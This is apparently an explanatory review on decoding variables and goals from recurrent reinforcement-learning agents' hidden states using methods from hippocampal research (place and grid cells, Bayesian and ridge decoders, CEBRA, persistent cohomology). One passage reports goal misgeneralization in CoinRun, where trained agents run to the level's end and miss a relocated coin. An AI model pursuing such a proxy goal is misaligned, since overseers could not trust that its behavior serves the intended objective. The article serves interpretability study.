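# Decoding goals and task variables from the memory of recurrent agents with methods from hippocampal research

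## Recurrent agents, their memory, and the cells that map space

An agent trained by reinforcement learning is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts its neural network so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely. Many such agents have a recurrent memory, a vector of numbers that the network updates at every time step and carries into the next. Nobody specifies what the network should store in this vector. Anyone with access to the network can copy the vector at any moment, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

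Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for half a century. They record cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals need for spatial learning. They use statistical models called decoders to recover the animal's position, and sometimes its destination, from the cells' joint activity. The same models work on an agent's memory, with the entries of the vector in place of the cells. A researcher can then ask whether a given variable can be decoded from the memory and whether the agent causally uses it.

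### Why an agent needs memory

In one version of the T-maze, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a cue that means left or right. The cue then vanishes, the agent walks ten identical steps, and at the junction it must turn to the side the cue indicated. A correct turn earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Each observation is four binary digits: two that carry the cue on the first step only, one that marks the corridor and one that marks the junction. The junction therefore looks the same whichever way the agent should turn. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits the T-maze to Bram Bakker's work of 2001.

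An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that matters for choosing the best action. The full history of past observations and actions contains the missing information, so a good policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) has to depend on that history. Because the history grows with every step, a network with a fixed number of units has to compress it.

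Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, work out how far memory can be compressed in a T-maze whose junction has K equally likely targets. They prove that an agent whose memory can take M different values decides correctly with probability at most M/K, or 1 if M is larger than K, because each memory value can point to at most one target. In the two-way maze, an agent without memory (M = 1) therefore cannot beat 1/2, while a single bit is enough for a perfect score. Their experiments agree with the bound in the classic T-maze, where a network without memory succeeded in 50% of episodes and a recurrent one in 100%.

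A memory may hold more information than the task requires. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes networks that learned to imitate an expert in this maze rather than to collect reward. With a two-way cue, every network that met the success criterion carried at least one bit along the corridor, and several carried up to half a bit more. None of them carried any information after the junction.

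### The recurrent update

A recurrent agent computes its new memory vector from the old one:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's previous action, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, which decoders read. The function $f$ is a network layer that uses the same weights at every step. Some designs leave out the previous action. In the T-maze, the cue enters this equation only on the first step, so it can influence the turn only if the hidden state retains it through every later application of $f$. This requirement can limit performance. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained recurrent agents on ten corridors in a row, each ten steps long and with a fresh cue, and then lengthened the corridors. Success fell below 50% when each corridor was 20 steps long and to zero at 30.

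Two designs of $f$ are common. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a new value for each entry of the vector and mixes it with the old value using learned gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. A long short-term memory (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell state, alongside $h_t$, and has separate gates for erasing from the cell state, writing to it and passing its contents to $h_t$.

The hidden state affects behaviour through small output layers called heads. The policy head turns $h_t$ into a probability for each action. The value head turns it into an estimate of the reward still to come, which the training algorithm uses to determine whether an action was better or worse than expected.

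In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this type, with a 512-unit GRU feeding both heads, in ForageWorld, a simulated arena much closer to an animal's life than a T-maze. The agent must find water and food, avoid predators and sleep when tired. It sees only a 9-by-11 window of the 96-by-96-square arena, and food patches run out, so it helps to remember where the others were. Replacing the GRU with a non-recurrent network hurt performance considerably.

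Estimating value can require more memory than choosing actions does. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in a T-maze with a 50-step corridor. They compared the hidden state with the belief, the probability of each possible state of the environment given the history, which is all that an optimal agent needs from the past. In this maze, the belief amounts to knowing the cue and the agent's place in the corridor, which gives 102 possibilities, or log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The hidden states of the best agents shared about 6.5 bits with the belief, although the choice of turn depends on only one bit. This is probably because reward lost 2% of its value with each step of delay, so an accurate value estimate depends on the remaining distance to the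 junction. Such an agent's memory does contain its position, but an experimenter who decodes it can't infer that position decides which way the agent turns.

### Three things called a "goal"

The word "goal" can mean three things here, and the difference matters for decoding. It can mean the target the agent is currently seeking, which in the corridor is the left or right arm. It can also mean the task variables that determine the target, such as the cue, or what the agent would pursue if its situation changed.

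In the plain T-maze, the target and the cue always match, so no decoder could distinguish them. Shchendrigin and colleagues separate them by placing markers called runes in the corridor. After an Invert rune, a "left" cue calls for a right turn, so the target depends on two task variables, the cue and whether a rune has flipped it. An agent can solve this maze by storing a target and flipping it when it crosses the rune. It can also store the cue and the flip separately and combine them only at the junction. Its memory may then contain no separate representation of the target for most of the episode, even if the agent turns correctly every time.

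The separation is also less complete than it looks. The rune appears in 80% of episodes, so a decoder that detected only the cue could predict the target correctly 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite side.

An agent's behavior in training may not show what it would pursue in changed situations. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left and must reach a coin, normally at the far right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on such levels ran competently to the end. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents still ran to the end and missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication and also reports that more varied training helped. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

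A decoder needs a label for every hidden state it learns from. Task variables are easy to label because researchers can read the cue and the rule from the simulator at each step. For the current target, they can take the label from the task (the correct arm) or from what the agent does next (the arm it enters), and these labels differ whenever the agent makes a mistake. In open-ended tasks, behaviour may be the only source of labels. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, placed an agent's choice of a food patch 50 steps before it ate there.

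No such label exists for what the agent would pursue across changed situations. During CoinRun training, "heading for the coin" and "heading for the end of the level" describe every moment equally well. Telling them apart requires altered levels, and the answer then describes the trained agent as a whole, so it does not vary from one hidden state to the next as the current target does.

### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

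A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in one or a few locations and is mostly silent elsewhere. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, reported the first place cells, in rats on a 24 by 36 cm platform. Of the 76 units they recorded, 8 fired solely or mostly when the rat was in a certain part of the platform facing a certain way, and some of these also needed a stimulus such as a restraining hand. From this limited evidence they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial map. Barry and Burgess (2014), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, review later recordings. Each cell fires in its own region, called its place field, which typically stays the same for days in a familiar environment. In a different environment the cells change their fields and firing rates, which researchers call remapping.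 A single cell's activity indicates little more than whether the animal is inside that cell's field, but the activity of many cells together is enough to locate the animal.

Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, upstream of the hippocampus, and each fires at many places. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, found the pattern of these places by letting rats run in an enclosure two metres across, larger than the usual boxes. Each cell's firing locations formed a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. Spacing ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells but varied by only about 3 cm within one cell's lattice. Neighbouring cells had the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices were shifted from one another, so a handful of cells together covered the entire floor. The lattices rotated when the experimenters rotated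 a cue card on the wall by 90 degrees, but they also persisted through 30 minutes of total darkness. The Nobel Assembly (2014) gave half of that year's prize in physiology or medicine to O'Keefe for place cells and the other half to May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser, who led the work on grid cells.

The persistence in darkness pointed to path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. From a known start $x_0$, the estimate after $t$ steps is $x_0$ plus the sum of the $t$ displacements. Barry and Burgess describe gerbils that search for a missing pup in the dark and carry it straight back to the nest. If an experimenter rotates the gerbil before the return trip, too slowly for its sense of balance to detect, its path home is off by the angle of the rotation. Errors also accumulate, and hamsters in the dark manage about three circuits of an arena before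 they are too disoriented to run directly home.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* why grid cells are well suited to this sum. Among cells that share a lattice, the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, by the same rule everywhere in the environment. Recordings from mice fit this theory less neatly. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* reports that darkness severely disrupted the grid pattern in mice, unlike in rats. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded 931 grid cells in mice that had to find a lever and then return home. The lattices that the cells showed during free foraging disappeared during this task, even with the lights on. On the way home in the dark, firing depended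 mostly on distance from the lever. The cells seem to measure distance afresh from useful landmarks rather than use one coordinate system for the whole arena.

A recurrent agent can also path-integrate, keeping the running total in its hidden state. The agents in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) move along a virtual track and must stop in a reward zone. They can find the zone by adding up their speed over time or by learning a cue that marks it, and mice solve the same task in both ways. Researchers disagree about whether to expect anything like grid cells in such networks.

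### Decodable and causally used

A variable is decodable if a model fitted on part of the data can predict it from the hidden state in held-out data better than a stated baseline. The baseline is 50% for the cue in the two-way maze, but a sensible baseline for the target in the maze with the Invert rune is 80%, the accuracy of predicting the target from the cue alone.

A variable is causally used if changing its representation changes the agent's behaviour to match the new value. Suppose an agent has seen the "left" cue, and halfway down the corridor an experimenter alters the agent's hidden state to represent "right". If the agent then reliably turns right over many episodes, it was using that representation. If it still turns left, the decoder may have found a trace of the cue that the policy head does not use, or the experimenter may have missed a second copy of the cue.

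Lambrechts and colleagues give a simple case in which an agent's memory carries information that the agent doesn't need to choose the best action. They added quantities to the T-maze that drifted at random and affected neither the reward nor the best action, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. Over training, the hidden state came to carry less information about these quantities. But when there were four of them, it still carried more information about them than about the cue and the agent's position, because there was so much more to know about them.

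Animal studies face the same problem. According to Barry and Burgess, when experimenters rotate the landmarks around a maze, place fields rotate and the animals search in the rotated location. On trials where the fields fail to follow the landmarks, behaviour generally goes wrong too. This close match is still a correlation, and a third factor could drive both. Dorrell and Whittington cite a more direct test for grid cells, in which removing a type of glutamate receptor from regions next to the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. Even so, a general impairment is weaker evidence than the definition of causal use requires. To meet that definition, an experimenter would have to shift the code by a known amount and find that the animal heads for the correspondingly wrong place.

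## How a variable is read out of population activity

Every decoder relies on a relation between activity and a variable, such as position. For place cells, a researcher measures this relation while a camera tracks the animal, then uses it in reverse to estimate the animal's position from the spikes alone.

### The Bayesian decoder for place cells

Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, describe a decoder that gives a probability for every location. It requires two quantities from a stretch of recording with known positions. One is $f_i(x)$, the average firing rate of cell $i$ at location $x$: the number of spikes the cell fired there, divided by the time the animal spent there. The other is $P(x)$, the share of its time that the animal spent at $x$. In a later window of $\tau$ seconds, cell 1 fires $n_1$ spikes, cell 2 fires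 $n_2$, and so on. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each location:

$$P(x \mid n) \;\propto\; P(x)\,\Big(\prod_{i} f_i(x)^{n_i}\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\tau \sum_{i} f_i(x)\Big)$$

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all locations turns it into probabilities. The product favours places where the cells that fired usually fire a lot. The more the recorded cells usually fire at a place, the more the exponential term lowers that place's probability, and only spikes can offset this. Silence from cells that usually fire at a place is therefore evidence against it.

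Suppose a rat is in either place A or place B. Cell 1 fires at 10 Hz (spikes per second) in A and 2 Hz in B, while cell 2 fires at 2 Hz in A and 8 Hz in B. In a window of 0.25 seconds, cell 1 fires twice and cell 2 fires once. If both places were equally likely beforehand, $P(x)$ cancels out, which leaves:

- for A: 10² × 2¹ × exp(−0.25 × 12) = 200 × 0.0498 ≈ 9.96
- for B: 2² × 8¹ × exp(−0.25 × 10) = 32 × 0.0821 ≈ 2.63

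The probability of A is therefore 9.96 / (9.96 + 2.63) ≈ 0.79. If the rat usually spends three quarters of its time in B, the same spikes give A a probability of 0.56. With equal priors and no spikes from either cell, the probability of A would be 0.38, because the two cells together fire a little more in A than in B.

The formula assumes that each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, which means that spikes occur at random around the average rate for that location. It also assumes that the cells fire independently of one another once the location is fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions and found them only roughly true. For example, place cells tend to fire in bursts, and the firing of cells with overlapping fields can be correlated.

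The decoder worked well anyway. As two rats ran around familiar mazes, the researchers measured firing rates in the first half of each session (7 or 10 minutes) and decoded position in the second half. The table gives the mean errors, converted to centimetres.

| Decoder | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the active cells' field centres | 31 cm | 20 cm |
| Linear readout fitted by least squares | 26 cm | 15 cm |
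| Bayesian | 19 cm | 6 cm |
| Bayesian, with a limit on jumps | 7 cm | 4 cm |
| Theoretical minimum | 2.9 cm | 2.1 cm |

Averaging the field centres did worst, partly because the average of two places on a looped track can fall in the middle of the maze, where the rat never goes. The Bayesian decoder made most of its large errors when a rat had stopped running and its cells fired little. The limit on jumps multiplies the formula by a second probability, which is small for locations far from the previous estimate. This brought the error close to that of the tracking system, about 5 cm. The limit adds information about how rats move, so the improvement doesn't mean the cells carry more information about position.

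### From spike counts to hidden units

This formula can't take an agent's hidden state as input, because a Poisson distribution covers only whole-number counts. The entries of a hidden state are real numbers, which lie between −1 and 1 in a standard GRU. A researcher could use a normal distribution for each unit instead, but the units of a trained network are often strongly correlated, so the independence assumption would be a poor one. Researchers usually skip the model of how each unit responds and fit a direct mapping from the hidden state to the variable.

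The Bayesian formula suggests a form for this mapping. For two places, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid n)}{P(B \mid n)} = \sum_i n_i \log\frac{f_i(A)}{f_i(B)} + b$$

where $b$ does not depend on the spikes. The evidence is a weighted sum of the counts. In the example, each spike from cell 1 adds log 5 ≈ 1.61, each spike from cell 2 subtracts log 4 ≈ 1.39, and $b$ is −0.5. The total is 1.33, which corresponds to the same probability of 0.79.

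Logistic regression keeps the weighted sum but learns the weights from labelled examples:

$$P(A \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and fitting sets $w$ and $b$ to the values that make the training labels most probable. This decoder suits variables with a few distinct values, such as the cue in the T-maze. If the variable has more than two values, the decoder learns a set of weights for each.

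For a continuous variable such as position, the usual choice is ridge regression. Stack the hidden states from $T$ time steps into a matrix $H$, with one row per step and one column per unit, and the matching labels into a matrix $Y$. After subtracting the mean of each column, ridge regression finds the weights $W$ that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, $\lVert Y - HW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$. The solution has a closed form:

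$$W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

The penalty matters because the units are correlated. If two units are exact copies, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, because any split of the weight between them fits the data equally well. If they are nearly copies, least squares may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. These weights fit noise in the training data, so the decoder predicts poorly on new data. With $\lambda$ above zero, the solution is unique and exact copies get equal weights.

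Besides needing labels, ridge regression assumes that the variable changes linearly with the hidden state, and logistic regression assumes the same of the log-odds of the variable's values. A more flexible decoder can find information that a linear one misses, but it may do some of the computation itself. In the results from rats, dropping the model of each cell also made the linear readout less accurate than the Bayesian decoder.

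### Testing the decoder on held-out data

A decoder with hundreds of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so its accuracy on that data is little evidence that it will work on new data. Zhang and colleagues decoded both halves of a session using firing rates from the first half. As they expected, errors were larger for the second half.

Holding out whole episodes or continuous stretches of time is safer than dividing time steps at random. A hidden state changes only slightly from one step to the next, so a random division would put near-copies of the test examples into the training set. In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted ridge decoders to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. The penalty $\lambda$ should also be chosen using only the training portion, because choosing it by test performance would inflate the test results.

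For continuous variables, a common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_t$ the decoder's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On held-out data $R^2$ can be negative, which means that the decoder did worse than the average would have done.

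Decoders of discrete variables are usually scored by accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common value. If an agent turns left in 70% of episodes, a decoder with 70% accuracy may have found no information about the turn in the activity. Another baseline comes from repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the decoder, which shows how accurate it can be when the labels have no real connection to the activity.

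### Decoding the past and the future

Researchers can also train a decoder to recover past or future values of a variable. They pair the hidden state $h_t$ with the label at step $t + k$, where a negative $k$ means the past and a positive $k$ the future. Fitting one decoder for each lag $k$ produces a curve of accuracy against lag. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by shifting the window in which they counted spikes. Their decoder was most accurate when the centre of the window was within about 100 milliseconds of the present.

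Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded displacement, the distance and direction from the agent's current position to its position at another time. They used both allocentric labels, which give directions fixed to the arena, such as north and east, and egocentric labels, which give directions relative to the agent's body. A separate decoder for each kind of label can show which frame of reference the memory uses.

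The baseline has to change with the lag. If an agent moves at most one square per step, guessing that it stays still gives a small error after one step but could be badly wrong after 100. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore compared their decoders with a baseline calculated from the agent's average displacement. A decoder that beats this baseline at a future lag still doesn't establish that the agent has a plan, because an agent that keeps walking in one direction is predictable without one.

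### Comparing populations by their similarities

A decoder fitted to one network does not transfer to another, because unit 12 in one does not correspond to unit 12 in the other. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by first comparing patterns of activity within each network. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method's central object as a matrix of the distances between the population's responses to every pair of conditions. The researcher then compares two populations by correlating their matrices. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to match individual neurons with individual model units, so the same analysis can compare two species, or a brain with a network.

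In the T-maze, a left or right cue and an early or late position in the corridor give four conditions, which form six pairs. If the hidden state represented only the cue, the distance would be small for the two pairs that share a cue and large for the other four. If it represented only progress along the corridor, the distance would instead be small for the two pairs from the same stage. Correlating the measured distance matrix with each prediction shows which fits better.

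*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) applied the method to agents in a labyrinth that mice have also learned. It compared two training algorithms. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, while PPO, the algorithm behind the ForageWorld agent, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both kinds of agent solved the maze. Their networks had no recurrent memory and shared the same design up to the output layers.

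The researchers looked at two kinds of similar locations, those that share the same best action and those that are equivalent by symmetry. In a two-by-two grid with the reward in the top right corner, for example, the top left and bottom right corners are equivalent by symmetry, although the best move is right from one and up from the other. Activity in DQN agents was similar for symmetric locations, while activity in PPO agents was similar for locations with the same best action. An agent trained with a third algorithm, which estimates values like DQN but gathers data like PPO, resembled the DQN agents. This suggests that the difference comes from what the algorithm learns to compute. The results also mean that two agents can behave equally well with differently structured internal codes, so a finding about one agent may not carry over to another.

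Representational similarity analysis needs labels only to identify the conditions. It assumes that the chosen distance measure captures the differences that matter. A variable that affects only a small part of the activity will barely change the distances, even if a decoder could recover it perfectly.

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of measurements from the same moments or episodes, such as hidden states and descriptions of behaviour. It finds a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the behavioural measures that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses this method to align agents' memories with their behaviour, with 20,000 task instances for each experimental setting. Because the method searches for high correlations, it finds some by chance.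 *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) provides a baseline from random networks, where the correlations stayed near 0.1 to 0.2, far below those in a trained navigation agent.

### Learned embeddings

An embedding represents each moment of population activity as a point in a space with a few dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions along which activity varies most. UMAP, a non-linear method, is designed to keep similar moments close together. Neither method needs labels. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used UMAP to reduce the recurrent-layer activity of navigation agents to two dimensions, then grouped the points into clusters. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched different segments of the agent's route, although the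 clustering did not use position. A researcher still has to work out by eye what the clusters mean.

CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, can use labels to shape the embedding. It trains a neural network on comparisons between moments. For each reference moment $x$, the method picks one positive example $y_+$ that should end up nearby and several negative examples $y_i$ that should not. The network minimises the average of

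$$-\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_i e^{\psi(x, y_i)}$$

where $\psi$ measures how similar two moments are in the embedding. The first term rewards closeness to the positive example and the second rewards distance from the negative ones.

CEBRA-Behaviour uses moments with similar labels, such as nearly the same position, as positive examples. CEBRA-Time uses moments close together in time, so it needs no behavioural labels. A hybrid version uses both.

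Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on hippocampal recordings from rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. With position and running direction as labels, the embedding formed a loop that matched the rat's path along the track and back. A decoder that estimated position from the nearest points in this embedding reached an $R^2$ of 0.73, with a median error of 5.8 cm. An embedding trained on shuffled labels had no clear structure, and decoding from it gave an $R^2$ of −0.50 and a median error of 44.7 cm.

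The shuffled comparison is important because the labels help create the embedding, so an orderly embedding of the training data is weak evidence. CEBRA-Time produced a similar loop without position labels, which is stronger evidence. But CEBRA-Time pulls neighbouring moments together, so anything that changes slowly will tend to give an orderly embedding.

CEBRA produces an embedding of neural activity, so a separate decoder is needed to predict a variable from it. *BrainWideBench* (2026) fits CEBRA to the training portion of each session, freezes it, and trains a small network to predict behaviour from the embedding. The choice of decoder can affect the result. *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data* (2025) reports that ridge regression predicted continuous behaviour from brain-imaging data better than the default nearest-neighbour decoder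 did.

CEBRA is also not always preferable to PCA. It gave better decoding than PCA on the rat data, but *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), which applies CEBRA to language models, derives a condition for its advantage in predicting activity that switches between several regimes. CEBRA has the lower upper bound on prediction error only if it separates the regimes well enough to outweigh any increase in the penalty for confusing them.

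CEBRA is also limited to a short, fixed window of activity and, as *BRAID* (2025) points out, does not learn how one state leads to the next. This probably matters less for reading an agent's memory than for reading a brain, because a GRU's hidden state already contains everything the network carries forward from the past. However, CEBRA still can't explain how the memory changes over time.

### Recognising a torus from its holes

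Topological analysis describes the overall shape of population activity. Grid cells are the clearest case. They come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation. When a rat walks one lattice spacing along one axis of the lattice, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate. The same happens along a second axis. The module's activity therefore loops back on itself in two independent directions, like the surface of a doughnut, or torus.

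Seeing this shape in data requires a way to count holes. Each moment of activity is a point in a space with one axis per cell, and a recording gives a cloud of such points. Persistent cohomology places a small ball around every point and lets all the balls grow together. As they overlap, they merge into connected pieces, enclose loops and seal off cavities, and eventually they fill everything in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably reflect the true shape, while short-lived ones are usually accidents of sampling. A plot of these lifetimes, the barcode, has a few long bars that identify the shape:

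| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One loop of the torus runs around the tube and the other around the central hole. The cavity is the inside of the tube.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six grid modules. For each module, they kept the 15,000 most active moments, reduced them to six dimensions with PCA and selected 1,200 representative points. While the rats explored an open arena, all six modules had the barcode of a torus. To test whether this could have arisen by chance, they shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which preserves the cell's own firing pattern but breaks its coordination with the others. In 1,000 shuffles, no hole lasted as long as the ones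 in the real data.

Other shapes can have the same barcode as a torus, so Gardner and colleagues used the two long-lived loops to give each moment two angles, which specify a position on the torus. Most cells fired around a single position on it. For five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the arena better than the rat's physical position did. To keep the comparison fair, they left that cell out of the calculation and took the torus coordinates from a different session.

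The analysis also worked in sleeping rats, where five of the six modules showed a torus during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. A decoder trained on the rat's location could not have established this, since a sleeping rat stays in one place. The result supports the view that connections among the grid cells produce the torus. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes loops in neural activity that come from a circular variable, such as head direction, from loops that come from the network. The variable can't be the source of the grid cells' torus, because positions in a flat arena don't form a torus.

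Finding the torus requires no position labels, but Gardner and colleagues used the rats' positions to decide which cells belonged to which module. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, instead grouped cells by how their activity correlated over time. They found tori even in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Without this grouping, they could not make out any shape when they applied UMAP and CEBRA to all 483 grid cells from one of Gardner's rats. They also warn that outlying points, or activity that covers only part of the shape, can distort the barcode.

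Failure to find a torus is weak evidence that grid cells are absent. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* reports that the torus becomes clearer as more cells are recorded. Small random changes to spike times can destroy it even when the cells' maps remain hexagonal. A *Correction* to that paper (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) shows that the torus weakens along an S-shaped curve as noise is added, so it can collapse over a fairly narrow range of noise.

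Finding a torus does not prove that the cells have hexagonal maps, since simulated cells with square lattices can produce the same barcode. Gardner and colleagues also mapped their two angles onto the arena floor and found that the angles changed along directions 60 degrees apart, as a triangular lattice requires.

### Turning a torus back into a path

The same activity recurs at every repeat of the lattice, so position on the torus does not specify position in the room. A continuous record of movement can resolve much of this ambiguity. *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces* (Yao and Yoon, 2025) reconstructs an animal's path by counting how many times its activity goes around each loop, much as counting a wheel's turns shows how far it has rolled.

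At each time step, the method takes the two torus angles, each between 0 and 2π, and adds a whole number of turns to each:

$$\tilde{\theta}_x^t = \theta_x^t + 2\pi M^t, \qquad \tilde{\theta}_y^t = \theta_y^t + 2\pi N^t$$

The method starts with $M$ and $N$ at zero. At each later step, it keeps each number or changes it by one, whichever places the new point closest to the previous one. For example, if an angle goes from 6.1 to 0.2, adding no turn would give a jump of 5.9 backwards. Adding one turn gives 0.2 + 6.28 = 6.48, a step of 0.38 forwards, so the method adds a turn.

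This method needs no position labels or training. It assumes that the recording is long enough to reveal the torus, and that samples are taken often enough that the animal never crosses more than one lattice repeat between them. Miscounting a turn around the torus displaces the rest of the path, so errors accumulate, as they do in path integration.

The result is also ambiguous in scale, rotation and skew, so before measuring accuracy, Yao and Yoon stretched, rotated and shifted each reconstructed path to fit the true one as closely as possible. This fitting improves the match even between unrelated paths, so they also fitted mismatched paths as a baseline.

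In simulations with 2,464 noiseless grid cells, the reconstructed paths closely followed the true ones. With real data from 111 cells in one of Gardner's recordings, the method distorted the shape of the rat's full 21-minute path. It was more accurate over 20-second segments, with an average error of 9.5% of the segment's size, compared with 23.7% for mismatched segments. One module therefore carries enough information to follow a rat's movements for a short time, although the test does not show that the brain uses the information this way. Yao and Yoon suggest that path lifting could also recover the movements of an artificial agent if its internal activity forms a torus.

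## What recordings from animals have shown about goals

Experimenters routinely decode an animal's current position from its hippocampus, often as a first check on their recordings. In 1993, Wilson and McNaughton recorded 73 to 148 hippocampal cells at once and predicted rats' movements from them. Decoding where the animal is trying to go is harder. An animal heading for food usually faces it, gets closer to it and expects to eat soon, so a cell that fires along the way could reflect any of these. Much of the work on goals has gone into designing tasks that separate them.

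### Direction and distance

In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) trained three fruit bats to fly around a room and land on a single perch to eat and rest. Their routes were so winding that the bats flew at every possible angle to the perch. Of 309 neurons in CA1, the hippocampal area that most of these studies record from, 58 (19%) fired according to the angle between the bat's heading and the direction of the goal. Nearly half of the 58 were not significantly tuned to the bat's location. The angles at which the 58 neurons fired most covered the full circle, but a disproportionate number fired most when the bat flew straight at the goal.

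Another property, found in 49 cells (16%), was firing most at a certain distance left to fly. Many of these cells fired most in the last two metres, where distance is hard to tell apart from the expectation of reward. Almost half fired most at longer distances, a few as far as ten metres out, which is harder to explain by expectation of reward.

To test whether the bats' cells were simply responding to the sight of the perch, the researchers put it behind a curtain that blocked vision, echolocation and smell. Of 158 cells in two bats, 43 were still tuned to the direction of the hidden goal. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 lost their tuning to the old spot. In a handful of cells the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, as a memory of the old goal might. The other 16 cells stayed tuned to the old spot even though it was now empty, which makes them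 harder to describe as goal cells.

Rats on the ground pose a further problem, because they rarely turn away from a goal they could walk towards. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, avoided this with a maze of platforms that rise and fall. The rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto the one that offers the better route to the goal. While it waits, it scans in all directions, so the researchers could measure how each cell fired when the rat faced away from the goal.

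In five rats, 142 of 456 place cells (31%) fired most when the rat faced at a particular angle to a fixed point, often directly towards it. These points were scattered on and off the maze, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. The sum of the cells' directional preferences pointed to the goal. After the goal moved, 28 cells still had such a point, and in 64% of them the point had shifted towards the new goal. The cells' place fields hardly moved. When the same rats foraged with no single goal, only 13% of place cells had such a point.

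Firing in the direction of the goal was also weaker before wrong choices. The difference already appeared in the four seconds before the platforms started to rise, when the rats could not yet know their options. But the rats also tended to face away from the goal while they waited before errors, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the weaker firing and the mistake.

### Cells that follow the reward

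In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) had mice run along a virtual corridor and changed only the location of the reward, giving water 366 cm along the corridor in some blocks of trials and 166 cm along it in others. They imaged thousands of neurons that fluoresce when active, in CA1 and the neighbouring subiculum. Of the cells that were active at a particular place on the track in both conditions, most either kept that place or changed it apparently at random. A separate group, 4.2% of the cells active in both conditions and 0.8% of all recorded cells, was active at a place that moved with the reward.

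When other mice switched between two corridors that looked different, the place cells remapped, but the reward cells kept firing near the reward. A downstream region could therefore use the same cells to locate the reward in either corridor, without learning a new code.

Mice slow down and lick as they approach a reward, and the cells might have been tracking that. Several comparisons count against this explanation:

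- Some of the cells became active one or two seconds before the mouse slowed.
- When mice paused elsewhere for no apparent reason, the cells stayed at their baseline.
- After the water arrived, licking increased more than fourfold while the cells' activity fell by nearly half.
- Mice sometimes slowed and licked at the place where the water had been in the previous block. The cells were much less active there than before the current reward.

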